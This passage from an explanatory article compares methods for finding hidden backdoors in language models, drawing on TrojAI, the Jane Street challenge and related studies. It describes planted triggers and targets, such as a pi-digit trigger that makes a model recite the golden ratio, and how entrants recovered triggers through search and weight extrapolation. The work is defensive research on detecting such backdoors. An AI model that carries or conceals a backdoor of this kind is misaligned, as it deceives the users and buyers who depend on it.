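Weight analysis isn't a dependable alternative either. Reese and colleagues report that it worked best on smaller models with a set of reference models for comparison, and became much less effective on large, complex ones. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds. The Jane Street entrants could subtract the weights of the exact model from which the backdoored one was made, an unusual advantage that someone who buys a model may not have.

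### Other choices that change the difficulty

BAIT's method can still be used when the hidden target is a fixed sentence, but may not be usable when the target is a behaviour. Model 1's output depends on the board in the prompt, and a scanner that uses ordinary questions doesn't provide one. CodeScan can detect a behaviour from generated text alone, even when the wording varies, but its user must name the security flaw in advance.

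The length of a fixed target can make detection easier or harder, depending on the method. If the target is a single token from Llama 2's vocabulary, there are 32,000 candidates. At the 15 to 32 minutes per search that Shen and colleagues measured for existing methods, testing them all would take between 11 months and two years on one machine, or a few days on a few hundred machines, which is a lot of computation but possible. A seven-token target has far too many candidates to test, but it gives BAIT more to work with. A one-token target would leave BAIT almost nothing to reconstruct after the first token.

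BAIT's evidence is also weaker if many ordinary answers begin like the target, so organisers can make the task harder by choosing a common opening. A familiar text causes a different problem, because a clean model may already know it. For example, a clean model that knows the golden ratio will probably continue "one point six one eight" correctly. A scanner would need to compare the suspect model with the original to tell a planted text from a well-known one.

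Organisers may also give away information through the way they train the model. If it has memorised poisoned examples, entrants may be able to extract the trigger and the target together, as Microsoft's scanner does. Zxsimon tried a method inspired by that work on the warm-up model and found nothing useful. Exaggerating the effects of the extra training worked better. With W₀ for the original weights and W₁ for the backdoored ones, the exaggerated model has the weights

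W₀ + α(W₁ − W₀),

where α = 1 gives the backdoored model itself. At an α of around 5, the warm-up model began writing out the golden ratio without the trigger. At 10, its output was mostly gibberish. This method needs no guess about the target, but it does need both sets of weights.

Once zxsimon knew the warm-up target, GCG quickly found triggers of two to eight tokens, most of them containing "pi". They worked less well in front of ordinary questions, so zxsimon repeated the search across many questions and found two that worked more generally. Neither was the planted trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, so they should count only if the challenge accepts any working trigger.

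The planted trigger may not have clear limits, though. Tushard reports that, according to Jane Street, the warm-up backdoor fired more broadly than intended, often on general mentions of pi. This misled the Alignment Forum author, who found several prompts that produced the golden ratio but kept looking because none seemed to be the exact trigger.

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a contest to find four secret image-model backdoors whose triggers were natural visual features. Of the five successful entries, two identified all four backdoors, two identified three, and one identified one. A natural feature is easier to recognise and name than an arbitrary sentence, so these results are weak evidence about text triggers.

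### Why results from different challenges don't settle the question

None of these challenges gave the same models to one group with the target and to another without it. BAIT scored 1.00 with hidden targets, but it only had to separate backdoored models from clean ones. Entrants in the 2023 challenge had every target but had to reconstruct the planted trigger sentences, and the winners' score for matching them was only 0.167. Because the tasks differed, BAIT's higher score doesn't show that hiding the target helps.

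Jane Street's results differ from BAIT's for other reasons too. Jane Street's large models had nearly 100 times as many parameters as those in TrojAI's round 19, and at least one had a behavioural target. People investigated them for weeks and submitted written explanations, while TrojAI ran programs unattended. The low number of solutions therefore doesn't measure how much of the difficulty came from the hidden targets, especially since some entrants may not have made a serious attempt.

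*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test. One team trained two similar image models, one with hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to identify the compromised model given different levels of hints. Methods based on adversarial attacks identified it every time when the second team had hints, while other methods gave mixed results. But the second team had two models to compare and knew that one was compromised, and hints can cover more than the target. The repair experiment by Zhang and colleagues compared results with and without the target identified, but it used text classifiers and assumed access to the poisoned data.

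A direct test would give every team the same backdoored and clean models, access and computing budget. Half the teams would receive a target for each model, with realistic decoys for the clean ones, and the other half would receive none. Organisers would need to run the test separately for targets that are fixed texts and targets that are behaviours. They would also need to score detection separately from recovery of the trigger, because existing results suggest that knowing the target helps far more with finding a working trigger than with finding the planted one.
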